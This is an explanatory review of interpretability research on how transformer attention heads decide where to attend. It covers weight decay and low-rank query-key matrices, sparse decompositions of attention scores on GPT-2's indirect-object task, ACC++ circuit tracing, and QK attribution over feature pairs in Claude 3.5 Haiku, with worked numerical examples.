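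In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) explain what such a penalty does when two matrices matter only through their product. In the first toy head, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 gave the score of 6. Weights of 20 and 0.3 give the same score, and so do two weights of √6. Half the sum of the squares is 6.5 for the first pair, about 200 for the second and exactly 6 for the third. Training with a penalty on squares favors the pair for which this value is smallest, and that smallest value equals the score.

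The same holds for whole matrices. Of all the pairs W_Q and W_K with a given product W, the cheapest costs

½ (‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) = Σ_k σ_k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and the σ_k are the singular values of W. The sum on the right is the nuclear norm of W. So the penalty on the squares of the factors acts as a penalty on the plain singular values of the product.

A penalty on σ² hardly pushes on a singular value that is already small, so weak directions survive. A penalty on σ pushes equally hard at every size, and it removes a direction completely if strengthening that direction would reduce the model's error by less than it adds to the penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues solve the simple case of a product of two matrices learning to fit a target. Each of the target's singular values shrinks by the penalty strength λ, and those below λ become zero. With targets of 1,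 0.6 and 0.3 and λ = 0.4, the product ends with 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A single matrix under the same penalty would end with about 0.71, 0.43 and 0.21, and would keep its full rank.

Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the two penalties have matching local minima, and that under idealized continuous training the gap between them shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. The pressure toward low rank therefore starts well before training ends. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, applies weight decay slightly differently, and they prove the link for it only under simplifying assumptions.

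They tested it by training language models of 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They measured "pseudo-rank" as the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the sum of all of them. Stronger weight decay on the attention weights sharply reduced the pseudo-rank of the QK matrices, and the common setting of 0.1 already reduced it noticeably compared with no decay. Performance changed little. With decay on the MLP weights held at 0.1, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

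In Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found that the nuclear norm and the penalty on the factors almost coincide for every head. This means weight decay was pushing the singular values toward zero, but not necessarily hard enough to remove many of them.

More recent measurements suggest that the rank often isn't low. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo-2 family. More weight decay again meant lower rank, but at the default of 0.1 the QK matrices were close to full rank, as were those of the finished, publicly released model. A decay of 1.0 cut the pseudo-rank roughly in half. Decay that strong can also raise validation loss. When Han and colleagues trained a model of the same size on seven times as much text, the loss was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1 and 2.706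 with a decay of 1.0.

This counts against explaining the legibility of ordinary models by weight decay, but it doesn't rule that explanation out, because pseudo-rank gives a long tail of small singular values a lot of influence. Suppose a head with 64 directions has five singular values of 10 and 59 of 0.5. It takes 57 of the 64 to reach 95% of the sum, so the head counts as nearly full rank. Yet the first five directions hold 97% of the sum of squares, so for most purposes the head has five directions. A few directions may therefore still dominate a head with near-full pseudo-rank. To find out whether they do, one would need the full list of singular values and a measure of how often real text produces vectors along each direction.

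In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately penalized the nuclear norms of each head's QK and OV matrices while training a layer with many heads to imitate an attention layer of an existing model. According to their analysis, the penalty should give each independent skip-trigram its own head with rank-one matrices, but keep an induction mechanism together in one head with a higher rank. They found heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction. However, the results were "always somewhat messy", and they suspect that the training was poorly tuned.

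### The indirect-object task

The best evidence for the second view comes from the scores a head computes on real text, rather than from its singular values. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task that Kevin Wang and colleagues had introduced. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do so, it has to distinguish the indirect object, Mary, from the subject, John. One measure of success is how far the logit of "Mary" exceeds the logit of "John".

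Wang and colleagues had identified several groups of heads that take part. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this kind of information to steer later heads away from the subject. Name-mover heads then attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so (9,9) is a name mover in the tenth layer.

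Franco and Crovella used 256 such prompts, with 106 different names. For each head, they computed the singular directions of the QK matrix, including its biases, and split the attention score of a token pair into its 64 terms, σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j). They looked only at cases where a head "fires", meaning that it puts more than half of its attention on one token. They excluded attention to the first token, which heads tend to attend to when they are otherwise inactive.

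They then separated signal from noise. The noise is the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less, and the signal is the rest. For example, if the terms are 9, 4, 1, 0.5, −1 and −2, the last four add up to −1.5, and adding the 4 would make the sum positive. The signal is therefore 9 and 4, which add up to 13, slightly more than the true score of 11.5.

The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The counts were similarly small on text from the Pile unrelated to the task.

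These counts are less impressive than they look, because the rule lets positive and negative terms cancel. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution and their total were two standard deviations above zero, the rule would keep only about nine of them, by my calculation. A head with no structure could therefore produce a count of ten or fifteen, though a count of one or two is less likely to occur by chance.

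The same directions also recur across prompts, which is more telling because random terms would not do this. The S-inhibition head (8,6) consistently used about six of its 64 directions, and the previous-token head (4,11) used mostly one. The name mover (9,9) used a larger set, though certain directions recurred often. The duplicate-token head (3,0) used a broad range, as expected from the matching calculation, since it has to recognize any token that occurs twice. When the heads were not firing, each still used a consistent but completely different set of directions.

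The directions that mattered were not simply those with the largest singular values. In one example, head (8,6) gave a token pair a score of 28.1 (about 3.5 after division by √64) and an attention weight of 0.83. The terms that made up the score were spread through the list of singular values. Franco and Crovella state that the effect comes from how the residual vectors line up with a few of the matrix's directions, not from low rank in the matrix.

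They suggest a reason for this. Among rank-one matrices of a given norm, the one whose two directions point along a particular pair of vectors gives that pair the highest score. So if training has to raise the score of a certain kind of pair, it may rotate one pair of singular vectors toward that kind. When a head has to detect several kinds of pair that are nearly orthogonal to one another, its singular vectors could then encode each kind with a few terms. This mechanism is plausible, but they didn't observe it during training.

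### Tracing a score back to its causes

A short list of directions also helps identify which earlier heads caused the attention. Nearly every earlier head writes at least a little into the 64 directions that a later head reads, so a trace that uses all of them implicates almost every earlier head. Franco and Crovella compared such a trace for the name movers (9,9) and (10,0) with one that used only the signal directions. With all directions, many heads had high contributions and the known connections were hard to see. With only the signal directions, (8,6) stood out for both name movers, and two more heads from the known circuit, (7,3) and (7,9), appeared for (9,9).

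They repeated this step backwards through the model from the name movers, each time keeping the fewest earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the contributions. They then kept only the most frequent connections. Of the heads that remained, 52% were in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and these made up 69% of the heads in that circuit. The other 48% of the remaining heads could be mistakes or heads that the earlier method missed.

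To check that the connections mattered, they removed or doubled the signal in an earlier head's output and measured the difference between the two names' logits. With some exceptions, the model got worse at the task when they removed a signal and better when they doubled it. The edits were very small, and the residual vectors before and after typically had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, made the procedure precise by asking what causes a head to attend from one token to another. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended there.

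Answering this means dealing with the softmax, under which a high score only matters relative to its rivals. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster for the same work, replace the softmax with a simpler quantity called relative attention:

relative attention(i,j) = score(i,j) − average score of the other available tokens

In "the dogs near the cat bark", the relative attention from "bark" to "dogs" is the score minus the average score, 8 − 1.2 = 6.8. Subtracting the average removes anything that adds equally to every key's score, as the softmax does. The result is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of the attention. Because relative attention is linear in the scores, it splits exactly into contributions from each singular direction, and then into contributions from earlier components.

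The search again found small subspaces, and removing the signals changed the model's performance on the task. It also found "control signals" that direct a head's attention to its default target, the first token. In GPT-2, these signals were on the key side, at the token that receives the attention. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, they were on the query side.

However, comparing a token's score with the average can miss another token that scores just as high. Suppose "dogs" and "cat" both score 8 from "bark", and 998 other tokens score 0. The relative attention to "dogs" is still almost 8, but its attention weight is only 0.43, because "cat" gets the same weight. A component that raises both scores equally would look important even though it doesn't affect how the head divides attention between the two tokens.

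### ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a revised method that works with the real softmax and uses much narrower candidate causes. Each candidate is one component's output along one singular direction, whereas the earlier method chose directions and components separately. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2, this gives about 7,500 candidates on each side of the score.

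ACC++ proceeds as follows on the query side, and similarly on the key side:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with high attention between them.
2. Split the query token's residual vector into the outputs of the embedding and of all earlier heads and MLP layers.
3. Project each output onto each query-side singular direction.
4. Estimate how much each of these pieces raises the attention weight. Remove the most important piece, recompute the weight, and continue until it falls below a threshold.

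The removed pieces are the signals. Each signal can be traced to an earlier component, and if that component is a head, the procedure repeats from there. The whole trace needs only one run of the model on the text.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. For the indirect-object task, the average number of connections per prompt fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small, from 354 to 147 in Pythia-160M, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used a single singular direction, which is the closest the evidence comes to the rank-one picture. A head may have 64 directions available, but when it attends to a particular token, it often depends on earlier components that each write along just one of them.

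Small circuits aren't necessarily readable, so the researchers also tested whether the signals have describable meanings. A language model looked at passages where a signal was strong and proposed a short description. A language model judge then checked whether the description fitted these passages more often than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, out of more than 13,000 signals in each model.

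The test is lenient, because a vague description can pass if it does reliably better on the right passages than on random ones. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest of the three models, failed it. This doesn't prove that larger models are less legible, since the models differ in more than size, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping that the method will scale. ACC++ can also find that an MLP layer wrote a signal, but not what caused the layer to write it.

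The traces also showed that the same head can find the indirect object using different signals in different prompts. In some prompts the indirect object comes before the subject, as in "Mary and John … John gave", and in others it comes after. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups according to this order. When the indirect object came second, several heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover (9,9) used that mark to find it. When it came first, the name mover relied on more general signals about parallel structure. Pythia's circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names. In a multilingual model, prompts in different languages used many of the same heads but partly different signals.

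### Every head obeys the bound

One objection to the second view is that low rank can't explain why some heads are legible and others aren't, because every head has it. The twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer all have rank at most 64, but Kamoda and colleagues found that the rule "attend to the other half of the word" fits some of them well and others badly. A head with random weights has the same limit, and nobody can describe what it does in a sentence.

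The limit is also not very restrictive. A head with 64 dimensions can, in principle, put 65 keys in any order, depending on the query. The stripe argument works at rank one but is much weaker by rank ten.

One reply is that effective rank varies between heads. In a random head of GPT-2's size, the largest of the 64 singular values should be only a little over twice the smallest, so no direction stands out. Training can concentrate the weight in fewer directions, and perhaps the legible heads are the ones where it has done so. One could test this by measuring how well a short rule predicts each head's pattern on new text and comparing the result with the head's effective rank. Neither Kobayashi and colleagues nor Han and colleagues did this. Their work explains how a head might come to have few strong directions, but does not show whether such heads are easier to describe.

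A better reply is that the head needs only a few of the matrix's directions to attend to a particular token, whatever the matrix looks like as a whole. GPT-2's heads mostly show this sparse use on the indirect-object task. But this reply changes the claim, because legibility now depends on how the model's residual vectors line up with the QK matrix, which can't be determined from the matrix alone. It also applies to only one act of attention at a time. If head (9,9) uses different signals for different word orders, a full description of the head may be long even if each case is simple.

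Some heads are also legible even though they use many directions. The duplicate-token head (3,0) uses a broad range of them, but its rule is just "attend to an earlier copy of this token". In the extreme case, a head could match tokens equally well along all 64 of its directions. Its singular values would all be equal, so it would have the highest possible effective rank, and you could learn nothing about what the head does from any single direction. Such a head would still be easy to describe because it does the same thing along every direction.

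Rebuilding whole attention patterns from rank-one terms has worked less well than explaining single scores. Jermyn and colleagues trained encoders that gave a head many possible rank-one terms, and tried to reproduce its pattern with far fewer active terms than d_head. They struggled to reach even a moderately good match, with a normalized squared error of about 0.25. Nearly all the useful terms concerned induction, and adding more terms didn't help. They suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one terms may be unable to reproduce the patterns, and have turned to terms of higher rank.

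The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks. Franco and Crovella started with a token that already had most of the attention and asked which terms gave it that attention. Jermyn and colleagues needed terms that also give every other token in the row its proper weight, including the tokens the head ignores.

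## Third view: attention has to be explained by pairs of learned features

ACC++ first finds the signals behind an attention score, then has a language model try to describe them. This second step failed for most of the signals in Gemma. Researchers who take the third view reverse the order. They first describe both tokens in terms of learned features that people can interpret, such as "first name", and then write the attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. If a few pairs supply most of the score, those pairs explain why the head attends where it does.

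### What frozen attention leaves out

Anthropic developed the approach to fill a gap in its earlier work. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLPs' output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt. Most of its nodes are active features, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to a later feature or to a logit.

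These contributions only add up properly if features affect one another linearly, and the softmax isn't linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore froze the attention patterns by running the model once on the prompt, recording the attention weights and treating them as constants. The resulting graph shows what the OV circuits move from token to token, but it contains nothing about the QK circuits.

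In the toy head from "the dogs bark", freezing the attention pattern hides the "noun" feature's effect on attention. Suppose the head's OV circuit copies the word "dogs" but not its "noun" feature. With the pattern frozen, "noun" contributes nothing to the output. But if you remove "noun" from the vector for "dogs" and run the head again, every score is 0, and the attention from "bark" to "dogs" falls from 0.995 to 0.33.

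Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" connect directly to the logit for "Sally". This is correct but nearly useless because it leaves out the earlier "Aunt", which is the reason an induction head would attend to the earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that for such prompts their method may even be a step back from the older work on two-layer models. They also saw that, because the attention score depends on two residual vectors, one can fix this by attributing the score to pairs of features, though the number of terms grows with the square of the number of features.

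### Multiplying out the score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, carried this out and called it QK attribution. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that the vectors at the query position i and the key position j become

x_i = Σ_m a_m f_m + β + ε_i

x_j = Σ_n c_n f_n + β + ε_j

Here f_m is the direction of feature m, a_m and c_n are the strengths of the features at the two positions, β is a bias that the autoencoder adds to every vector, and the ε's are errors, the parts it fails to reconstruct. Substituting both into x_i^T W x_j, and leaving out the factor 1/√d_head, gives

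score(i,j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m c_n (f_m^T W f_n) + Σ_m a_m (f_m^T W β) + Σ_n c_n (β^T W f_n) + β^T W β + terms with ε_i or ε_j

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same expansion without the errors and separates the two factors in each feature pair's term. The factor f_m^T W f_n depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. The factor a_m c_n depends on the text and is zero unless the query token has feature m and the key token has feature n.

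With 100 features active at each position, the sum has more than 10,000 terms, and QK attribution sorts them by size. Normalization and rotary position embeddings complicate this in real models. If the model normalizes the residual stream before the head reads it, the method has to replace the normalization with a linear approximation for the text being analyzed. Rotary position embeddings make the matrix between the two vectors depend on how far apart the tokens are, so the score also reflects positional information that neither vector contains. Kamath and colleagues say that the method extends to the common architectures, but they describe it for plain attention.

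The following table gives invented values for the terms in the attention score between the query "bark" and the key "dogs", in a version of the toy head with a bias and an imperfect autoencoder. The rows are pieces of the query token's vector and the columns are pieces of the key token's.

| | "noun" | "plural" | bias | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"verb"** | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **"plural"** | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
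| **bias** | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **error** | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The sixteen terms add up to 10.2, and the top two account for 8 of that. The 1 in the bias row means the head slightly favors nouns whatever the query is. The bias column adds up to 0.9, but every available key has the same bias, so this amount cancels in the softmax. The seven terms that involve an error add up to 0.3, although their absolute values add up to 1.7. A small total error can therefore include fairly large terms that happen to cancel for this pair of tokens but might not for another.

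### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has far too many heads for anyone to inspect all their tables, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate which heads carry each edge of the attribution graph. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer, the contribution of head h is

a_s a_t (v_t^T W_O W_V v_s) · A_h(i,j)

where v_s and v_t are the directions of the two features, a_s and a_t are their strengths, and W_O and W_V belong to head h. They call this number a head loading.

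The calculation works because the two features are in adjacent layers. Over longer distances, information can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping the layer, there are 13 choices at each layer and about 138 billion routes through ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features at every layer, so that each step passes through at most one head. The drawback is that the steps through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are, and an attribution may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

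### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their largest terms fit two heuristics, attending to any name and attending specifically to names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the selected heads. The OV circuits still received the original vector, so the heads could copy "Sally" as well as before if they attended to it. When the researchers removed the features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is better evidence than the list of terms, because the terms would add up to the score even if their labels were wrong.

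They had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads for this effect. They suspect a "hydra" effect, in which a later head begins to attend to "Sally" once an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many, which fits that explanation. They leave a closer study to future work. In any case, a correct account of one head's score may be of little use in predicting what the model will do without that head. They don't expect the heads to play the same role in other texts.

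In the second half of the mechanism, the "Sally" position receives the information that it holds an aunt's name. In the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head does this. In Haiku, the heads that do it get most of their attention score from "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". The same key-side features respond to "Mr.", so the rule is about names and titles. The rule is incomplete, because "Sally" should attend to the nearest title when a text has several, and Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis.

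A variant of the prompt shows that several pairs of features can contribute to a head's attention to the same token. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appears earlier in the text, Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak.

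A single direction on each side could not produce this. Suppose the two interactions contribute 4 and 3. In a rank-one table, every entry is a row number times a column number, so the two cross terms would also have to multiply to 12, and at least one would have a magnitude of at least √12 (about 3.46). Both are weak, so the table has rank at least 2. A head with 64 or 128 dimensions can easily have that rank, but one main direction can't describe it. Kamath and colleagues add that even two interactions are a drastic simplification. For example, the query-side bias interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

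### Opposites and multiple choice

When prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku outputs "grand" (big). The older attribution graph showed features for "small" feeding features for "large", and Anthropic's researchers guessed that some heads reverse the meaning of what they copy. QK attribution shows that such heads attend partly because of "opposite" features at the query. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, Haiku became much less likely to output "grand" and began to produce words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features at the key had a similar but weaker effect.

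*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines an "opposite of large" prompt in a model with sparse attention. Five query–key pairs in late layers carry 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small". The paper reports agreement with Kamath and colleagues, and both do trace the behavior to a few attention components. But in the sparse model the "opposite" features act mainly on the keys, whereas in Haiku the effective ones were on the query side.

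The multiple-choice example is more interesting because the answer depends on knowledge. Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The older graph showed only that Haiku had copied "B" from the right place. According to the QK attributions, "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B attract the heads that do the copying. These features interact with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They attract the heads more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer.

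Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, again only on the key side, which changed the model's answer. Their explanation covers how Haiku finds an answer it has already marked as correct, but they could not establish how it works out that 1945 is correct. Part of the input to the "correct answer" features comes from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, and error terms obscure what arrives from other tokens.

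### Heads that check for agreement

Haiku answers "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt says "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features coming from "banana", many of them general features of nouns, were much the same in both cases, but the heads that carried them differed.

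One set of heads, called concordance heads, attends from the color to "banana" when the two go together. Another set, called discordance heads, attends when they don't. A "yellow" feature at the query and banana features at the key raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. A "red" feature at the query has the opposite effect. The two sets then write different outputs to the residual stream, one leading to "Yes" and the other to "No".

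Freezing attention hides this comparison completely, because it happens in the QK circuit and the OV circuits only pass on the result. To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues used the prompt with "yellow" and weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, though scaling several together had a stronger effect.

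Turning "No" into "Yes" took more steering than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues speculate that different concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, and that "Yes" requires every check to pass, whereas one clear mismatch is enough for "No". The same heads also separate 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, which makes it less likely that they are specialized for the colors of fruit. Features for numbers that are five apart interact with "5" or "6" in the expected way, though again there is no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum.

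The QK matrices provide further evidence that doesn't depend on an autoencoder. Their eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. As with the matching tables of Elhage and colleagues, positive eigenvalues mean that a direction tends to score well with itself. A concordance head would then favor pairs of tokens whose vectors have something in common, and a discordance head would favor pairs whose vectors point in opposing directions.

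For this to explain the banana example, the vectors for "yellow" and "banana" would have to overlap, perhaps because the "banana" vector already includes some of "yellow". Kamath and colleagues don't test that. They mention the eigenvalues only briefly and give no figures, so it's hard to tell how unusual these heads are. But the signs of the eigenvalues agree with the feature pairs, and a badly trained dictionary could not have caused that.

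Other work also splits attention scores into feature pairs. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread applies QK attribution to a head that attends between rhyming lines, and the top terms involve the sound at the end of a line. The website Neuronpedia lists the top feature pairs for attention components of the open model Qwen3-1.7B. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) multiplies features through the QK circuit in a two-layer model and recovers an induction circuit, but the model was too weak to show much else.

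### Learning the pairs directly

A general sparse autoencoder isn't an obvious choice for finding these pairs. It learns to reconstruct the whole residual vector, most of which a given head doesn't use, and it learns each feature without regard to what it will be paired with. One could instead learn the pairs from the attention patterns.

Bilinear dictionary learning, a 2024 technique, does this in two stages. The first stage trains one dictionary for queries and one for keys to jointly reproduce the head's attention patterns. Differences between very low attention scores hardly affect these patterns, so the dictionaries don't need features to represent them. The second stage puts an adjustable weight on every pair of a query feature and a key feature, and penalizes nonzero weights so that only the pairs needed for the pattern keep them.

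With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, a layer of GPT-2 Small has about 69 million possible entries. Researchers tried the technique on three layers and kept between 25,000 and 51,000 entries in each, and the attention patterns stayed close to the originals. That is a reduction of more than 99.9%, but the figure overstates the method's success, because most of the features had stopped firing during training and removing their pairs had no effect. Among the features still in use, the reduction was 80 to 90%. Many of the remaining pairs also made no sense to the people who examined them.

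Jermyn and colleagues used a more restrictive method, which they call QK diagonalization, to try to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one terms. The first query feature may interact only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on. With 2,400 features on each side, each head would have 2,400 possible interactions instead of 5.76 million, and each interaction could be interpreted as a unit.

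This experiment failed to match the patterns with a reasonable number of active terms. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on the scores. When Jermyn and colleagues trained on one head at a time, the other features mostly stopped firing. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, the other features stayed active, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects canceled out. The researchers found this puzzling because the training penalized active features, and these features brought no benefit.

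The large number of induction features is less surprising. A rank-one pair can match only one kind of thing, such as "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X", so a head that matches everything needs many pairs. Some of the pairs were more abstract, with features for induction on surnames, on syllables in words that start with C or K, and on words for directions. A small group of pairs may therefore describe part of an induction head well, even though the full set can't reproduce the head's attention pattern.

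Jermyn and colleagues suspect the rank-one restriction is the cause, but they can't rule out poor training, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. If they are right about the restriction, attention has to be explained by pairs of subspaces, which are harder to label than pairs of directions.

### From feature pairs to rules

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to explain what a head does on any text, rather than its attention in one prompt. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and tried to predict when each output feature is active from the head's input features.

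For a given output feature, they use two numbers. The attention score, f_q^T W f_k, measures how strongly query feature q attends to key feature k. The value score of k measures how much attending to k raises the output feature. If both are positive, they get a skip-gram rule, "k … q → output". This is the skip-trigram of Elhage and colleagues with features in place of tokens. For example, one feature in the first layer is active when "If" occurs earlier in the text and the current token is "then".

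They tested the rules by predicting whether an output feature is active at the end of a passage. For each feature, they took the 100 passages where it was most active and 100 where it was inactive, and kept half for evaluation. About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well. Results were worse in later layers, which also needed more rules.

This test is fairly easy because it leaves out passages where a feature is only weakly active. It also concerns the head's output, so a rule can pass without predicting the attention weights. Most people who call a head legible don't mean that it can be described by a list of 100 rules, although some of the lists may reduce to a phrase such as "Canadian cities".

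The other kinds of rules are more valuable because they include the competition between keys for attention, which a list of skip-trigrams leaves out. In an absence rule, a distractor attracts more attention than the useful key and lowers the output feature's activation. For example, one feature follows the rule "://… com" and is active at the end of web addresses. If "twitter" appears earlier in the text, it draws attention away and the feature weakens. Someone who looked only at passages where the feature is active would label it "end of a web address" and have no reason to suspect that "twitter" affects it.

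Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding up to four copies of the distractor to the start of passages. On average, each copy weakened the output feature further. The exact share of features with distractors is uncertain, since their figures range from over a fourth to a majority. Between 5 and 25% of the passages that contain a skip-gram pattern also contain its distractor. They also found a few counting rules, including a first-layer feature that is stronger when "games" occurs several times.

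The method assumes that the feature that attracts attention is also the feature whose content matters. This assumption fails for a head that attends to the previous token and outputs whether it was an adjective, because the head attends by position but its output depends on word class. The method also treats each pair of features alone, although an attention score is a sum over all pairs, so a negative pair can outweigh the positive one in the rule.

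### How much depends on the dictionary

All of these explanations depend on which features the researchers trained. Sparse dictionaries often split a concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The larger the dictionary, the narrower its features tended to be. If "noun" and "verb" each split into ten kinds, the single term of 6 in the toy head becomes a hundred different pairs across different texts, and no single pair captures the rule "verbs attend to nouns". Researchers usually get around this by grouping similar features by hand, which loses information and can lead to wishful labeling.

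A related problem is that the sum in QK attribution is always exact, because the error terms contain whatever the features miss. An exact sum is therefore not evidence for the features. In the multiple-choice question, errors left the explanation incomplete. Kamath and colleagues don't report the average share of the score that comes from errors, so it is hard to judge how complete the other explanations are.

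One reply is that the interventions would not have worked if the features were arbitrary. This is fair for the features Kamath and colleagues steered, though these came from a few chosen prompts. A stronger reply would be to find the same kind of structure without a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds such structure by comparing keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't.

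For each query q, the method takes a matching key k⁺ and a non-matching key k⁻ that are otherwise alike. It then averages the products q k^T over many examples and subtracts:

ΔC = E[q (k⁺)^T] − E[q (k⁻)^T]

Anything unrelated to the match contributes equally to both averages and cancels in their difference, ΔC. For example, let the query be (c, p), the matching key (c, r) and the non-matching key (−c, r), where c, p and r are each 1 or −1 at random. The first average has a 1 in the top left corner, the second has a −1 there, and all other entries are 0. The difference has a 2 in that corner and zeros elsewhere, so it has rank one and picks out the first coordinate of both the query and the key. In general, the singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the subspaces of the queries and keys that carry the match, and its rank gives their dimension.

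The paper applies this to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Llama, some heads look through a list for items of a requested category, such as fruit. Each of five categories had rank one. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved some, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, such as from a fruit to an animal. Swapping random coordinates moved far less.

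In a second task, the prompt places nine objects in labeled boxes and asks which box one of them is in. Heads find the right box partly by the order in which the objects appeared, which used 2 or 3 dimensions, and partly by the object's identity, which used 9 or 10. Identity would be expected to use more dimensions if matching many different items takes many directions. Swapping both sets of coordinates moved most of the attention to another box, but the two subspaces did not fully explain the scores.

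So low-dimensional, interpretable matches between queries and keys can be found without a learned dictionary. But the method also depends on human choices, because a researcher must already know which match to look for. In artificial tests, it failed when a head had too few dimensions for its features and stored them in superposition.

### Explaining one position at a time

A QK attribution explains one score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. In "the dogs near the cat bark", the largest term in the score of "dogs" pairs "verb" with "noun" and contributes 6. It contributes the same amount to the score of "cat", so it explains why "bark" attends to nouns but not why it prefers "dogs".

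Kamath and colleagues accept this limitation. Their method gives the terms for every position, including negative ones, but someone has to look through them by hand to find out why a head ignored a particular token. Part of the problem has a simple solution. The score is linear in the key vector, so the difference between two scores is

score(i,j) − score(i,m) = x_i^T W (x_j − x_m)

again leaving out the scale factor, and assuming no rotary embeddings. One can split this difference into feature pairs in the same way. For "dogs" against "cat", the "verb" and "noun" term cancels. Number contributes 2 for "dogs" and −2 for "cat", so the whole difference of 4 comes from agreement in number. The relative attention of Franco and Crovella follows the same idea, with the average of the other tokens in place of "cat". Neither version tells a researcher which rival to compare with, and in a long text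 there may be thousands.

### Reading feature pairs from the weights alone

Since f_m^T W f_n depends only on the weights, one could also compute it for every pair of features and read the table without running the model, as Elhage and colleagues did with tokens. In a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, these QK tables are generally harder to read than the corresponding OV tables. In one head, a large positive entry pairs a query feature for numbered lists with a key feature for surfaces. In another, many of the largest entries pair a feature with itself, so legal text attends to legal text, which is easier to understand but not very informative.

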